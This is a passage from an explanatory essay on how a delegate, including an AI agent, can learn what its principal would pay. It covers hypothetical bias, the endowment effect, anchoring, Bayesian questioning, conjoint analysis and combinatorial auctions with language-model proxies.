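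Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, go further and argue that "hypothetical bias" is badly defined. Suppose a charity wants to build a park, and a supporter who values it at $20 pledges $30 to get the project started, then gives $5 and hopes that others pay for the rest. The pledge is six times the payment, but it was only 50% too high, while the payment was 75% too low. They also dismiss most laboratory tests, because these compare choices that have consequences with questions that have none, and so show little about surveys that do affect decisions. The objection is strong for donations. It is weaker for a bottle of soda, because the buyer cannot get it without paying and so has little reason to hold back.

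### Which way a principal will err

A principal's answer to their own delegate usually affects the outcome, so the likely error in that answer depends on how the principal expects the delegate to use it.

| What the delegate does with the figure | Likely error in the figure |
|---|---|
| Stores it in a profile, with no purchase in view | No strategic reason to err; too high if the principal forgets their budget |
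| Searches up to that price, then asks before buying | Too high, because more offers come back and the principal can refuse them |
| Bargains with it, or waits for the price to fall | Too low, because a low figure may bring a better deal |
| Buys at the lowest firm quote, if the figure covers it | None from strategy |

Self-image can raise or lower the figure in any of these cases. The meta-analyses mostly describe people in the first row, so their 21% is a poor guide to someone who expects the delegate to haggle.

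A delegate can also ask for a choice instead of a number. Carson, Groves and Machina give the example of a bar owner who asks customers whether to replace the only draught beer, a domestic brand at $1, with an import at $2. Customers have no reason to exaggerate, because the bar will serve only the winning beer. Similarly, if a delegate is certain to buy one of two bicycles, a plain one at $52 or one with a rack at $60, the principal does best to name the one they prefer. The answer shows whether the rack is worth $8 to them, but not the most they would pay for either bicycle.

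### Correcting what people say

Survey researchers have tried to remove the bias by changing the question. *Cheap talk* means warning respondents that people often overstate what they would pay, and asking them not to. A *certainty follow-up* is a question about how sure they are of their answer, so that the analyst can discount doubtful ones. A *consequentiality* script emphasizes that the answers matter. According to Crane, Penn and Hu found that these reduced the gap by 41%, 99% and 95% respectively.

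Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, pooled 67 studies and found that cheap talk lowers stated values by about 20%. This is nearly the same effect as the earlier 41%, which is the share of the gap between stated and actual values that cheap talk closes. If people say they would pay $120 for something they would buy at $60, closing 41% of the $60 gap lowers their answer to about $95, a fall of roughly 20%. Penn and Hu also found that cheap talk works better where the actual bias is larger.

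The 99% figure needs more caution because the analyst chooses the certainty cut-off, and a strict enough one will bring down almost any average. Atozou and colleagues, who note that this choice can be subjective, find that certainty corrections cut the ratio by a little under half and that cheap talk cuts it by about a quarter. Even when the average is exactly right, the correction may be wrong about individuals. Suppose two people say they would pay $60 for the bicycle, and both really would. The cautious one rates their certainty at 6 out of 10 and the confident one at 10. A cut-off of 8 discards the cautious person's answer, even though it is correct.

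Carson and Groves complain that researchers tend to count anything that lowers the amounts people say they would pay as a success. Telling people that others lied about what they would pay might lower their answers by making them suspect that the product disappointed earlier buyers. A milder script, which only asks people to check that they could afford the price, avoids this problem and would suit a delegate better. Stressing that the answer matters is riskier because, although it may make a careless principal think harder, it also reminds a shrewd one that the answer could affect the price.

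Discounting every answer by the average bias would be worse than any of these. Dividing a stated $60 by 1.21 gives about $50. If the principal really would pay $60, the delegate would turn down the $52 bicycle and the principal would miss an $8 gain.

### What a purchase record shows

What people say they would pay is still useful because their purchases don't reveal their exact limits. A purchase at $52, like a yes to a take-it-or-leave-it offer at that price, shows only that the buyer's limit was at least $52 that day. A refusal shows that the limit was no higher than the price offered, provided that the person saw the offer and had the money. Both bounds also depend on the alternatives the buyer had.

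Suppose a delegate can see that its principal bought a bag of coffee beans every month for ten months at $12, then bought none for two months after the shop raised the price to $15. The simplest explanation is that the principal's limit lies between $12 and $15, say at $13, but the record would look the same if the principal had been travelling, never saw the new price and would pay up to $25. If the limit is $13, a delegate that buys at $15 costs the principal $2 a bag. If it is $25, a delegate that refuses to buy costs them $10 a bag, and each further month without a purchase will seem to confirm that the limit is below $15.

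The $12 may not be a safe lower bound either. The principal may have believed the beans were organic and would pay only $8 after learning they aren't. Or the principal may have forgotten to cancel a subscription, in which case the ten purchases reflect one decision made almost a year ago.

Economists use the extra wages that dangerous jobs bring to estimate what people would pay for a lower risk of death. Carson, Groves and Machina point out that this calculation assumes workers know the actual risks, which is demonstrably false. Carson and Groves add that people often put much less time and effort into a market decision than into a survey answer. A delegate that relies only on its principal's past purchases will therefore repeat those made in a hurry.

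Surveys do not always give the higher figure. Carson and Groves cite a 1996 comparison of survey answers with values inferred from behaviour outside the laboratory, such as house prices. The two were highly correlated, and the survey values were, if anything, slightly lower. This does not prove the surveys right, because Murphy and colleagues note that estimates from behaviour contain a lot of unexplained variation. But it is a reason not to assume that the survey answer is wrong whenever it differs from behaviour. If a principal says $25 for the coffee and the record suggests $13, the delegate should ask about the two missing months before it relies on either number.

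## Whether a person has one true price

Correcting the price a principal states assumes that the principal has a true price and misstated it. Some economists and psychologists doubt that people have one. In their experiments, people price a thing differently once they own it, or after someone mentions an unrelated number. If prices shift this easily, a principal may have no true limit for a delegate to find, even with repeated questions.

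### Owners ask for more than buyers offer

In standard economic theory, a cheap mug should be worth about the same to a person whether or not they own it, so their willingness to pay and willingness to accept should nearly match. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) tested this in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. They gave mugs to a random half of the students in a class and let them trade with the other half. Because the mugs were assigned at random, about half should have changed hands. Over four rounds at Cornell University, only a fifth of the expected trades took place, and buyers' and sellers' prices came no closer with practice.

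The students might have been bluffing to move the price, so the researchers ran another session with a randomly drawn price, as in BDM. The median seller still wanted $5.75, while the median buyer would pay $2.25. People put a higher value on a thing once they own it, which economists call the *endowment effect*.

Being given a mug makes sellers slightly richer, which could lead them to hold out for more money. To test this, Kahneman and colleagues added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and decided at each price whether to receive a mug or the cash. Choosers and sellers had the same options, since both would go home with either a mug or money, so wealth couldn't explain a difference between their valuations. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87.

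Standard theory allows a large gap between what a person will pay and what they will accept for things that money can't replace. Someone might be able to spare only $200 to buy back their grandmother's ring, yet refuse $5,000 for it if they owned it. A campus mug has plenty of close substitutes, so the theory doesn't explain a large gap for mugs well.

Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler raised a harder objection in 2005. Before asking people about mugs, they gave them training and 14 rounds of paid practice with BDM using small lotteries, and the gap disappeared. In *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* (2010), they say that experimenters can turn the mug gap "on and off" through their procedures. This suggests that many earlier sellers and buyers had misunderstood the task.

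Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011), in *The Willingness to Pay—Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, also found no gap for mugs with these procedures, but they found a persistent one for lotteries, both in their own data and in Plott and Zeiler's practice rounds. Plott and Zeiler replied that the lottery answers were full of mistakes. In the 2011 experiment, an average of 23% of people gave an irrational price for a ticket certain to pay a fixed sum, such as 20 pence. Sellers also tended to price a risky ticket as if it were sure to win, and buyers as if it were sure to lose. If so, the two sides disagree about the odds, and the gap is weak evidence of how much they like the ticket.

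Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, failed to replicate the mug result. The gap remained even among people who never chose a plainly inferior option. The original mug experiments also included a check for confusion. Before trading mugs, students used the same rules to trade tokens that the experimenter would redeem for a known sum, and 91% of the expected token trades took place. Students who misunderstood the rules should have traded tokens badly too. Confusion probably enlarges the gap in some experiments, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause.

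### A selling price says little about a buying price

A delegate could account for the gap between a person's buying and selling prices if that gap were the same for everyone. For example, if owners always asked for twice what they would pay, the delegate could learn one price and calculate the other.

Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, show that people don't have a single price for both buying and selling, at least for lottery tickets. They asked each of 4,000 US adults to price the same tickets as a buyer and as a seller, and paid them according to their choices. A typical ticket gave an even chance of about $10 or nothing. On average, people asked for 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and would pay 68% to buy it. For a ticket with an expected value of $5, that is about $4.50 to sell and $3.40 to buy.

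Individuals varied a lot around the averages. About 58% of people asked for more than they would pay, 12% gave equal prices, and 30% would pay more than they asked. That last share could be as low as 15%, because the price lists were too coarse to measure small gaps. The correlation between people's buying and selling prices was −0.11, so those who would pay more for a ticket were, if anything, slightly more likely to sell one for less.

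Careless answers would weaken any correlation, so it matters how much of this result is noise. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, an earlier paper on the first 3,000 people, compared each person's prices for two different tickets. The two selling prices had a correlation of about 0.70, and the two buying prices about 0.75. If these figures measure how reliable the answers are, then

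observed correlation = true correlation × √(0.70 × 0.75) = true correlation × 0.72.

Noise would therefore reduce a perfect correlation to about 0.72. The raw correlation in the full sample was −0.08. Dividing it by 0.72 to correct for noise gives −0.11, the same figure the researchers reached with a more elaborate method, so noise cannot explain the lack of a strong positive relationship.

The type of person and the type of good may matter more. The corrected correlation was 0.16 among University of Pittsburgh students and 0.32 among people in the top 5% of a short intelligence test. A lottery ticket is also an unusual good, because nobody is fond of one and everyone can see what it pays. People differ much more in how they value ordinary things. Chapman and colleagues give the example of someone allergic to a food, who would pay little for it and also sell it for little. Similarly, a keen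 cyclist will probably pay more and ask more for a bicycle than someone who can't ride. So a high buying price for a bicycle suggests a high selling price, but a delegate has no good basis for a fixed mark-up from one to the other.

The usual explanation of the endowment effect is *loss aversion*, meaning that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. This explanation would still allow a person to have a single underlying price. Suppose having a mug is worth *G* dollars to a person, and losses weigh *λ* times as much as gains. In the simplest version of the theory, an owner counts the mug as a loss and asks for *λG*, while a buyer counts the money as a loss and offers *G*/*λ*. If *G* is $42.43 and *λ* is about 1.41, the person would ask $60 to sell the mug and pay $30 to buy it. The delegate could then recover *G* by multiplying the two prices and taking the square root.

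The evidence for this version is poor. A chooser gives up neither a mug nor money, so choosers should state *G*. The formula predicts $4.52 from the $7.12 and $2.87 in the mug experiment, but choosers said $3.12. It did better in a repeat of the experiment, predicting $3.74 when choosers said $3.50. More seriously, Chapman and colleagues measured loss aversion separately, using gambles in which people could lose money, and found that more loss-averse people did not have larger gaps. They found weak evidence of a link only among people with very high test scores. A delegate that used the square root would be relying on a theory that fails for most people.

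### Numbers and questions that move the answer

*Anchoring* is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, reported that even random numbers could affect how much people would pay. They asked students to write down the last two digits of their social security number, say whether they would pay that many dollars for an item, and then state the most they would pay. A later paper by the same team, *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, reports that for a bottle of wine, students whose numbers were in the lowest fifth gave an average maximum of $8.64, while those in the highest fifth gave $27.91. The digits are random, so the two groups should have had the same taste in wine.

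The students still valued better or larger versions of a thing more highly, even though an arbitrary number had influenced their initial valuations. Ariely and colleagues conclude that people's purchases can form a sensible-looking pattern without revealing what they truly want. If this is right, a delegate can't treat consistent answers as evidence that it has found the principal's real price.

How much weight this deserves depends on whether the anchoring effect is real, and later experiments have had mixed results. The wine study had only 55 students, or about 11 in each fifth, according to Ariely's account in HuffPost, *The Fallacy of Supply and Demand*. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman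 and Sloof, 2020) asked a large sample of people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price, and found that the price had no effect on their valuations.

Some reported failures to replicate may not be failures. *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), a post on the research blog Data Colada, argues that the results of one well-known replication attempt were entirely consistent with the original study. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) notes that anchoring is robust in the classic tasks that ask for a numerical judgement, but that studies of what people would pay have had inconsistent results.

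An irrelevant number is therefore unlikely to triple a principal's price. But the numbers in a delegate's questions are usually relevant. If the delegate asks, "Would you pay $90 for this bicycle?", the principal may reasonably take the $90 as a hint about what such bicycles cost. Asking for the principal's limit before mentioning any prices is safer.

A person's answer can also depend on the form of the question. In a *preference reversal*, a person chooses one thing over another but puts a higher price on the one they turned down. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this for gambles in 1971. Suppose a person can have either a 90% chance of $10 or a 10% chance of $100. Many people prefer the $10 ticket but ask for more money to part with the $100 ticket. A delegate that knew only their prices would choose the $100 ticket for them, even though they prefer the other.

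Karni and Safra proved that BDM can give the wrong price for a gamble, which suggests another explanation for the finding. The person's preferences may be stable, and the selling price may fail to measure them. Both the finding and this objection concern gambles, so neither is strong evidence about a sound bicycle.

Chapman and colleagues found a related problem with their survey questions. Some questions fixed a gamble and asked what guaranteed sum would be equally attractive. Others fixed a guaranteed sum and asked how large a gamble's prize would have to be to make the two equally attractive. Both types should measure the same caution about risk, but for two pairs of questions the correlations were only 0.05 and 0.09. Answers to the fixed-gamble questions correlated with people's selling prices, while answers to the fixed-sum questions correlated with their buying prices. People seem to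 treat whatever the question holds fixed as something they already own.

### Discovered, constructed or held as a range

Plott's *discovered preference hypothesis*, from 1996, holds that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to find them. Someone who has never owned a good bicycle may say one is worth $40 to them, ride one for a month, and realise it is worth $60. On this view, learning the true price means predicting the price the principal would settle on after enough experience. The hypothesis also implies that the $40 was an error, even though it was sincere and the principal would have acted on it.

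This is plausible for things people buy often. It also fits a 2016 study, which Chapman and colleagues cite, in which people with trading experience asked less for consumer goods than others did but would pay about the same. If experience brings people closer to their real price, the buying price may be closer to it than the selling price. But in the mug experiments, the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices persisted over repeated rounds, and Ariely and colleagues found that anchoring did not fade with experience of the good.

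Trading can also make people seem to have discovered their prices when they haven't. Ioannidis and colleagues found that people's selling prices for the wine became more alike within each group that traded together. If people had been discovering their own tastes, there is no obvious reason their prices would have converged within groups. The traders may have copied the market price, or sensibly treated it as information about the wine's quality. A delegate that saw its principal's price settle would have the same difficulty telling why.

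Slovic and others hold that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, producing a new number from whatever comes to mind. Chapman and colleagues describe research in which sellers of basketball tickets thought about the pleasure of going to the game, while buyers thought about the cost of attending. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* adds that preferences are malleable until a first decision "imprints" them, and largely fixed afterward.

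If people construct their prices, a delegate can learn how its principal would answer a particular question in particular circumstances, but the principal has no earlier price for that answer to match. The answer can still be wrong, for example because the principal forgot that the bicycle needs a $15 lock or let a salesman's number sway them. The delegate can correct these faults by supplying the missing facts and asking again. It is also partly responsible for the result, because its first question may help set the price it later treats as the principal's own.

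Another possibility is that a person's value for an object is a range. In a theory called *cautious utility*, which Chapman and colleagues consider among the best fits to their results, a person may be unsure whether an object is worth $2 or $5. When selling, they hold out for $5 in case they are giving up something valuable. When buying, they offer no more than $2 in case they are overpaying. The buying and selling prices are then the two ends of the range, and they need not be correlated across people. The theory doesn't naturally explain people who would pay more than they would accept, so it needs a variant for them in which people act on the more optimistic value.

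When a person's price is a range, the delegate has to learn both ends of it. Buying at $1 or selling at $6 is clearly right, and buying at $6 or selling at $1 is clearly wrong. If the delegate buys at $3, even the principal can't say whether that was a mistake. If the delegate is at fault, it is for buying without asking first.

None of these views fits all the evidence. The strongest claims that people construct their prices rely on anchoring experiments that replicate unevenly, and the main support for the view that people discover them is a training result that one team confirmed and another could not reproduce. Experience probably gives people a fairly definite price for their weekly coffee, but their price for a first bicycle is probably much less definite. A delegate can reasonably start by assuming a range, because it would need only an extra question or two if the principal has one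 exact price. If it instead assumes an exact price when the principal has only a range, it may make trades that the principal never clearly wanted.

### A mug worth $30 to buy and $60 to sell

Suppose a principal owns a mug and wants at least $60 for it, but would pay only $30 for it if it belonged to someone else. A delegate with permission to buy and sell should accept no less than $60 for the mug while the principal owns it, and pay no more than $30 for it when the principal doesn't.

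Trading on both limits is safe because the delegate never pays more than $30 or accepts less than $60, so it makes at least $30 whenever it buys a mug and later sells it. But it does nothing when the price is between the two limits. If mugs trade at $45, a principal who has the mug keeps it, and one who lost it in a move goes without. Two people with these limits will never trade the mug with each other.

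Some of the people in the lottery surveys had the opposite pair of limits, which is dangerous because they would pay more than they would accept. If a principal would pay $60 for the mug and sell it for $30, a delegate that followed both instructions could buy at $60 and sell at $30, leaving the principal $30 poorer with no mug. A dealer who noticed could repeat the trade until the principal's money ran out. The delegate should refuse to act on such a pair until the principal has compared the two numbers.

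The delegate should respect the limit that the principal holds when the offer arrives. If it instead split the difference and used $45 for everything, it would sell the mug for $50, leaving the owner $10 worse off by their own valuation at the time. Once the mug is gone, the same person values it at $30 and may feel $20 better off. But a delegate that can appeal to how the principal will feel afterwards can excuse almost any sale, including one that earns it a commission.

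The delegate does need to check the $60, because it may be only an asking price. Or the owner may refuse less because $60 is the usual market price and anything lower feels like a bad deal, even though the mug itself is worth only $30 to them. The delegate can ask, "If someone offered you $50 today and nobody would ever offer more, would you rather have the money or the mug?" An owner who still chooses the mug probably means the $60.

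Alternatives change this limit, as they did the bicycle owner's, so an owner who can replace the mug for $40 should accept $50. Kahneman and colleagues likewise expect no reluctance to sell when a perfect substitute is available for less, or when the goods are held for resale. If the delegate can buy a mug for $40 and already has a firm buyer at $50, the principal's $30 limit doesn't matter, because the principal will resell the mug rather than use it.

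The remaining difficulty is knowing when a buyer becomes an owner. Suppose the delegate buys the mug for $28, and the next day a collector offers $50. The endowment effect can appear as soon as a person is holding an item, but in informal pilot tests Kahneman and colleagues found it weaker when people had only a right to receive the item later. The principal will probably gladly take the $50 if the mug is still in the post, but may want $60 a week later, when it is on their desk.

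## How a delegate narrows down a price by asking and observing

Even if a principal's price is only a range, a delegate can estimate where it lies by asking about particular prices and watching what the principal buys. Answers can be unreliable, because people misread questions, answer carelessly, or say yes too easily when no money is at stake. *Bayesian updating* is the standard way to combine such answers. The delegate assigns a probability to each possible price limit, and after each answer it raises the probability of the limits that would make that answer likely and lowers the probability of the others.

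### Two questions about a bicycle

Suppose the delegate knows only that the most the principal would pay for a bicycle is somewhere from $0 to $100, and treats every figure in that range as equally likely. It asks, "Would you buy this at $50?" and the principal says yes. Assume that people answer such questions wrongly 10% of the time.

Before the question, half of the probability lay above $50. A principal with a limit above $50 says yes 90% of the time, and one with a lower limit says yes by mistake 10% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the answer and divides by the total:

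P(limit above $50, given a yes) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The other 10% stays below $50, in case the yes was a mistake. The next question that splits the probability in half is at about $72, rather than the $75 it would be if answers were perfectly reliable. If the principal says no to $72, then 72% of the probability lies between $50 and $72, 18% lies below $50, and 10% lies above $72. The next question that splits the probability in half is then at about $60.

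The result depends on the error rate the delegate assumes, which can differ between yes and no answers. Since people tend to overstate what they would pay, a delegate might assume that they wrongly say yes 20% of the time and wrongly say no only 5% of the time. A no at $50 is then stronger evidence than a yes, because it puts 94% of the probability below $50, while a yes puts 83% above it.

Repeating a question helps only if the mistakes are independent. If they are, a second yes at $50 would raise the delegate's confidence from 90% to almost 99%. But a principal who wrongly believes the bicycle comes with a lock will make the same mistake twice, and the delegate will become more confident for no reason.

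The delegate can include purchases in the same calculation. Suppose it thought the principal who stopped buying coffee when the price rose from $12 to $15 was equally likely to have a limit above or below $15. If someone with the higher limit would still have a 30% chance of buying nothing, perhaps because they were travelling, the missing purchase lowers the probability of the higher limit from 50% to 23%. A second month without a purchase adds little evidence if the same trip would explain both.

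### Choosing the next question

To compare questions, researchers use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and a certainty has none. The *expected information gain* of a question is

uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the limit were known

For the first bicycle question, at $50, a yes and a no are equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. The second is 0.47 bits, because the principal sometimes answers wrongly, which would leave the answer uncertain even if the delegate knew the limit. The gain is 0.53 bits. A first question at $90 would gain only 0.21 bits, since the delegate can already guess that the answer will be no.

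The second term matters more when some questions are vaguer than others. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 20 Questions, the game of guessing what someone has in mind. "Is this person European?" gains 0.80 bits of information, because it splits the candidates about evenly and anyone who knew the person's identity could answer it. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" gains 0.01 bits, because although the answer is equally unpredictable, knowing the person's identity would hardly help to predict it.

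Instead of halving the possibilities, a delegate could try the price most likely to be right. Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero (2026), in *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can waste questions. In their example, an auctioneer has one item and needs a price that exactly one of two bidders will accept. The bidders' values are $2 and $1, $4 and $3, or $6 and $5, with probabilities of 25%, 35% and 40%. The price most likely to work is $5. But if it fails, the auctioneer still can't tell which of the two lower pairs is the true one, because neither bidder would want the item at $5 in either case. Trying the prices in order of likelihood takes 1.85 rounds on average.

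An opening price of about $3.50 works only 35% of the time. But if it fails, the values must be $6 and $5 if both bidders are interested, or $2 and $1 if neither is, so the second price always works. The average falls to 1.65 rounds. Paul Tosta and colleagues prove that the difference can grow without limit. In one family of auctions with 100 possible sets of values, trying the likeliest price takes 34 rounds on average, while a halving strategy takes at most seven. The usual saving is less clear, because in larger simulated auctions a Bayesian rule that looks only one step ahead needed fewer rounds on average than their trained system in three of four settings, counting only the auctions that every method completed.

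### When another answer would change nothing

Suppose that after the principal says yes at $50, the seller offers the bicycle for $30. The delegate's average estimate of the principal's limit is now $70, so buying should leave the principal about $40 better off. If the delegate asked "Would you buy at $30?" and heard a surprising no, its average estimate would fall only to $52, still well above $30. No single answer to another such question can change the decision, so a delegate with authority to buy can stop asking.

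Even perfect knowledge of the limit would be worth only 90 cents on average, because there is a 6% chance that it is below $30. If the offer were $65 instead, perfect knowledge would be worth about $6. A reasonable stopping rule is to ask another question only if the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the principal's time and patience. A delegate that still has to bargain benefits more from a precise estimate, because it must decide which counteroffers to refuse.

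The decision also affects which question is best. Suppose the $30 offer had arrived before the delegate asked anything. The $50 question has the highest information gain, but it can't improve the decision. The delegate should buy after a yes, and a no lowers the average estimate to exactly $30, so buying and refusing are equally good. Asking "Would you buy at $30?" gains less information (0.46 bits) but raises the principal's expected benefit from $20 to $21.60, because a no would justify refusing.

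Some recent systems choose questions based on how the answers will be used. *VISTA* (2026), a method for inferring a user's values from a few survey answers, picks each question for what the answer should reveal about the preferences it must later predict, rather than for how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's values in general. It can also ask some users fewer questions than others.

### Turning features into dollars

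To price the other bicycles in the listings, the delegate needs to know what each feature is worth to the principal. Conjoint analysis works this out from choices between products, using a *random utility* model. The model gives each product a score:

score = (sum of the weights of its features) − *a* × price + a random term

The person chooses the product with the highest score. The weight *a* measures how much a dollar matters to them, and the random term stands for everything the analyst can't see, such as mood or inattention. In the most common version, the *logit* model, the chance of choosing product A over product B is

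1 / (1 + e^−(*S*A − *S*B))

where *S*A and *S*B are the scores without the random term. The analyst looks for the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable. If a feature has weight *b*, then

dollar value of the feature = *b* / *a*

A feature's dollar value is the price increase that cancels its benefit. Suppose the person's choices give a price weight of 0.05 per dollar and a weight of 0.40 for a luggage rack. The rack is worth 0.40 / 0.05 = $8. New tyres with a weight of 0.35 are worth $7, and a rusted chain with a weight of −1.25 takes off $25. If a plain bicycle has a weight of 3.0 compared with buying nothing, it is worth $60. The delegate can then value bicycles it has never asked about, at $75 for one with a rack and new tyres and $35 for one with a rusted chain.

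The 3.0 can come only from choices in which the principal was free to buy nothing. Dividing by the price weight magnifies any error in that weight. If the true weight could be between 0.03 and 0.07, the rack could be worth between $5.71 and $13.33. A delegate will have this problem if it has seen its principal choose only among similarly priced products, because those choices reveal little about how much a dollar matters to the principal.

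Researchers have also applied this arithmetic to the models that delegates run on. *PriceBench* (2026) infers price sensitivity and willingness to pay from the bookings that 28 language models make. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) has models choose between two hotel rooms at a time, and finds that the implied values differ by model and vary over a very wide range when the researchers add information about the user. A delegate that has little information about its principal has to start from its model's default values, so its first estimate may reflect the model more than the person.

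### Language models that plan their questions

In principle, a language model could ask good questions without any of this calculation. Choudhury and colleagues found that the models they tested, such as GPT-4o, often guessed things that earlier answers had ruled out, and became more overconfident as the conversation went on. Their method, BED-LLM, therefore adds a program around the model:

1. The model lists possible answers, and the program discards any that conflict with what the user has said.
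2. The model suggests several multiple-choice questions.
3. The program estimates the expected information gain of each question and asks the best one.

GPT-4o correctly guessed a celebrity within 20 questions 45% of the time when simply told to ask informative questions, and 86% of the time with BED-LLM. Without the discarding step, the rate was 52%, so keeping track of old answers mattered about as much as choosing new questions. Most earlier methods ignored the second term of the information-gain formula and picked the question that split the candidates most evenly. A version of that approach reached 63%.

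BED-LLM helped less with learning tastes than with learning facts. In a second test, the questioner could ask five questions to learn a simulated user's taste in films before recommending ten films. BED-LLM's recommendations earned higher ratings than those from plain prompting, but plain prompting was a stronger baseline here than in the guessing game.

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, train the skill into the model instead. A Bayesian program first works through thousands of practice conversations, and an 8-billion-parameter model then learns to imitate it. In one task, a simulated user rates films by eight features with hidden weights and answers ten questions about which of two films it prefers. The program learns the weights with a logit model like the one above. Before training, the film the model recommended ranked on average in the middle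 of the 40 candidates, no better than chance. After training, it ranked about a tenth of the way down the list.

A model trained only to imitate the program's questions and recommendations found the user's best film 8.5% of the time. It had usually gathered much of the information it needed but couldn't use it to choose a film. A model also trained to write down its current estimate of the weights before each question, and a score for every film before recommending one, found the best film 34.5% of the time. Models trained on two kinds of task did no better on a third than the untrained model, so a delegate that has learned to ask well about films may still ask badly about bicycles.

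### When the goods come in bundles

Adding up the values of separate features or goods gives the wrong total when one affects the value of another. A bicycle lock is worth nothing to someone without a bicycle, and a second bicycle may be worth much less than the first. In the worst case, the delegate needs a separate value for every combination. Three goods make seven combinations, six make 63 and 20 make more than a million.

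A *combinatorial auction* lets people bid on bundles of goods, and governments use such auctions to sell radio spectrum. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that any procedure guaranteed to find the most valuable division of *L* goods between two people, whatever their tastes, must in effect reveal a price for each of the 2^*L* − 1 bundles, however it asks its questions. Practical methods therefore depend on people's tastes being simpler than in the worst case.

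Lahaie and Parkes (2004) use two types of question in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*. A *value query* is a question about what a particular bundle is worth to a person. In a *demand query*, the person is shown prices and a proposed bundle, and either confirms that it is the best choice at those prices or names a better one.

Suppose a bicycle alone is worth $60 to a principal, a bicycle with a lock $78, and a bicycle with a lock and a helmet $90. The bicycle costs $50, the lock $12 and the helmet $15. Buying the bicycle alone would leave the principal $10 better off, buying it with the lock $16, and buying all three $13, so the principal asks for the bicycle and lock. The delegate learns from this one reply that the pair is worth at least $62, that the lock adds at least $12, and that the helmet adds no more than $15. These are limits rather than exact values, but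 the principal only had to decide what to buy.

Lahaie and Parkes's main idea is to use a demand query to check a guess. The delegate estimates what each bundle is worth to the principal, and the auctioneer uses the estimates to propose a bundle and prices at which that bundle should be the principal's best choice. If the principal prefers another bundle at those prices, the delegate must have the wrong value for at least one of the two, and value queries can correct it. The number of questions depends on how complicated the principal's tastes are. A principal whose tastes over six goods can be described with three basic bundles would need to answer at most about 21 questions, instead of 63.

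The delegate often needs even fewer questions, because it doesn't have to learn each person's preferences in full. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) describes the aim as finding a good division of the goods. If nobody else wants the helmet, the auctioneer can give it to the principal without knowing whether it adds $12 or $30.

Later systems use machine learning to estimate the values of bundles that nobody has asked about. *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019) uses value queries, and *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2023) uses demand queries. *Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2024) combines the two. Its auction starts with demand queries because an auctioneer that knows nothing yet would have to ask for the values of random bundles, which people find hard to judge. It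 switches to value queries later because demand queries give only bounds on a bundle's value. In some auctions, no number of demand queries can guarantee much more than half of the achievable value. In simulations, the combination needed up to 58% fewer queries than earlier methods.

Fewer questions also mean fewer chances to reveal private information. *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026) points out that when large investors answer such questions before a trade, their replies may show how urgently they need to buy or sell.

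### Guessing from a short conversation

A language model can use ordinary knowledge to fill in values a person hasn't stated. If a student says they want a tablet for drawing, the model can guess that they would also value a stylus. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) tested how many questions this saves in a combinatorial auction. Each delegate submits a list of bundles and values. The auctioneer works out the best division and prices, and each delegate reports whether its principal is satisfied. Any delegate whose principal is not satisfied revises its list, and the auctioneer tries again.

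The experiment had 27 simulated principals in nine groups of three. Each group bid on six items, such as tablets and headphones, jams, or scooters and bikes. Huang and colleagues counted how many exchanges each principal needed with their delegate before the auction reached 75% of the maximum total value.

| Delegate | Exchanges to reach 75% |
|---|---|
| Fixed algorithm using value and demand queries | 10 |
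| Language model chooses between the same types of query | about 10 |
| Language model also guesses the values of other bundles | 4 |
| As above, with one open question at the start | 2 |

The claimed fivefold reduction in queries is from the first row to the last. Letting a language model choose the queries didn't reduce their number on its own. The reduction came from having the delegate guess the values of bundles it hadn't asked about, and from one open question that gave it a basis for those guesses.

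A delegate that guesses too high may make its principal overpay, so Huang and colleagues multiply every guess by 0.75. If the model guesses $72 for a bicycle worth $60 to the principal, the delegate bids $54, which is still below the bicycle's value. If it correctly guesses $60, it bids only $45 and may lose a bicycle that sells for $50. Guesses are also less useful for learning exact values. A hybrid that guesses at first and then switches to the fixed algorithm gets close to the principal's values sooner than the fixed algorithm alone, but needs about ten more exchanges to learn them exactly.

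The simulated principals probably made the open question look more useful than it would be with people. GPT-4o-mini played both the principals and the delegates, so the delegates may have guessed well partly because they shared the principals' assumptions. The researchers also gave each principal a written description of their tastes, with dollar values for particular bundles and a method for valuing the rest. Few people have such complete notes to draw on when they answer an open question. Huang and colleagues checked that a Google model derived similar values from the same descriptions, which suggests that the descriptions are clear, but not that real people's values are as easy to guess.

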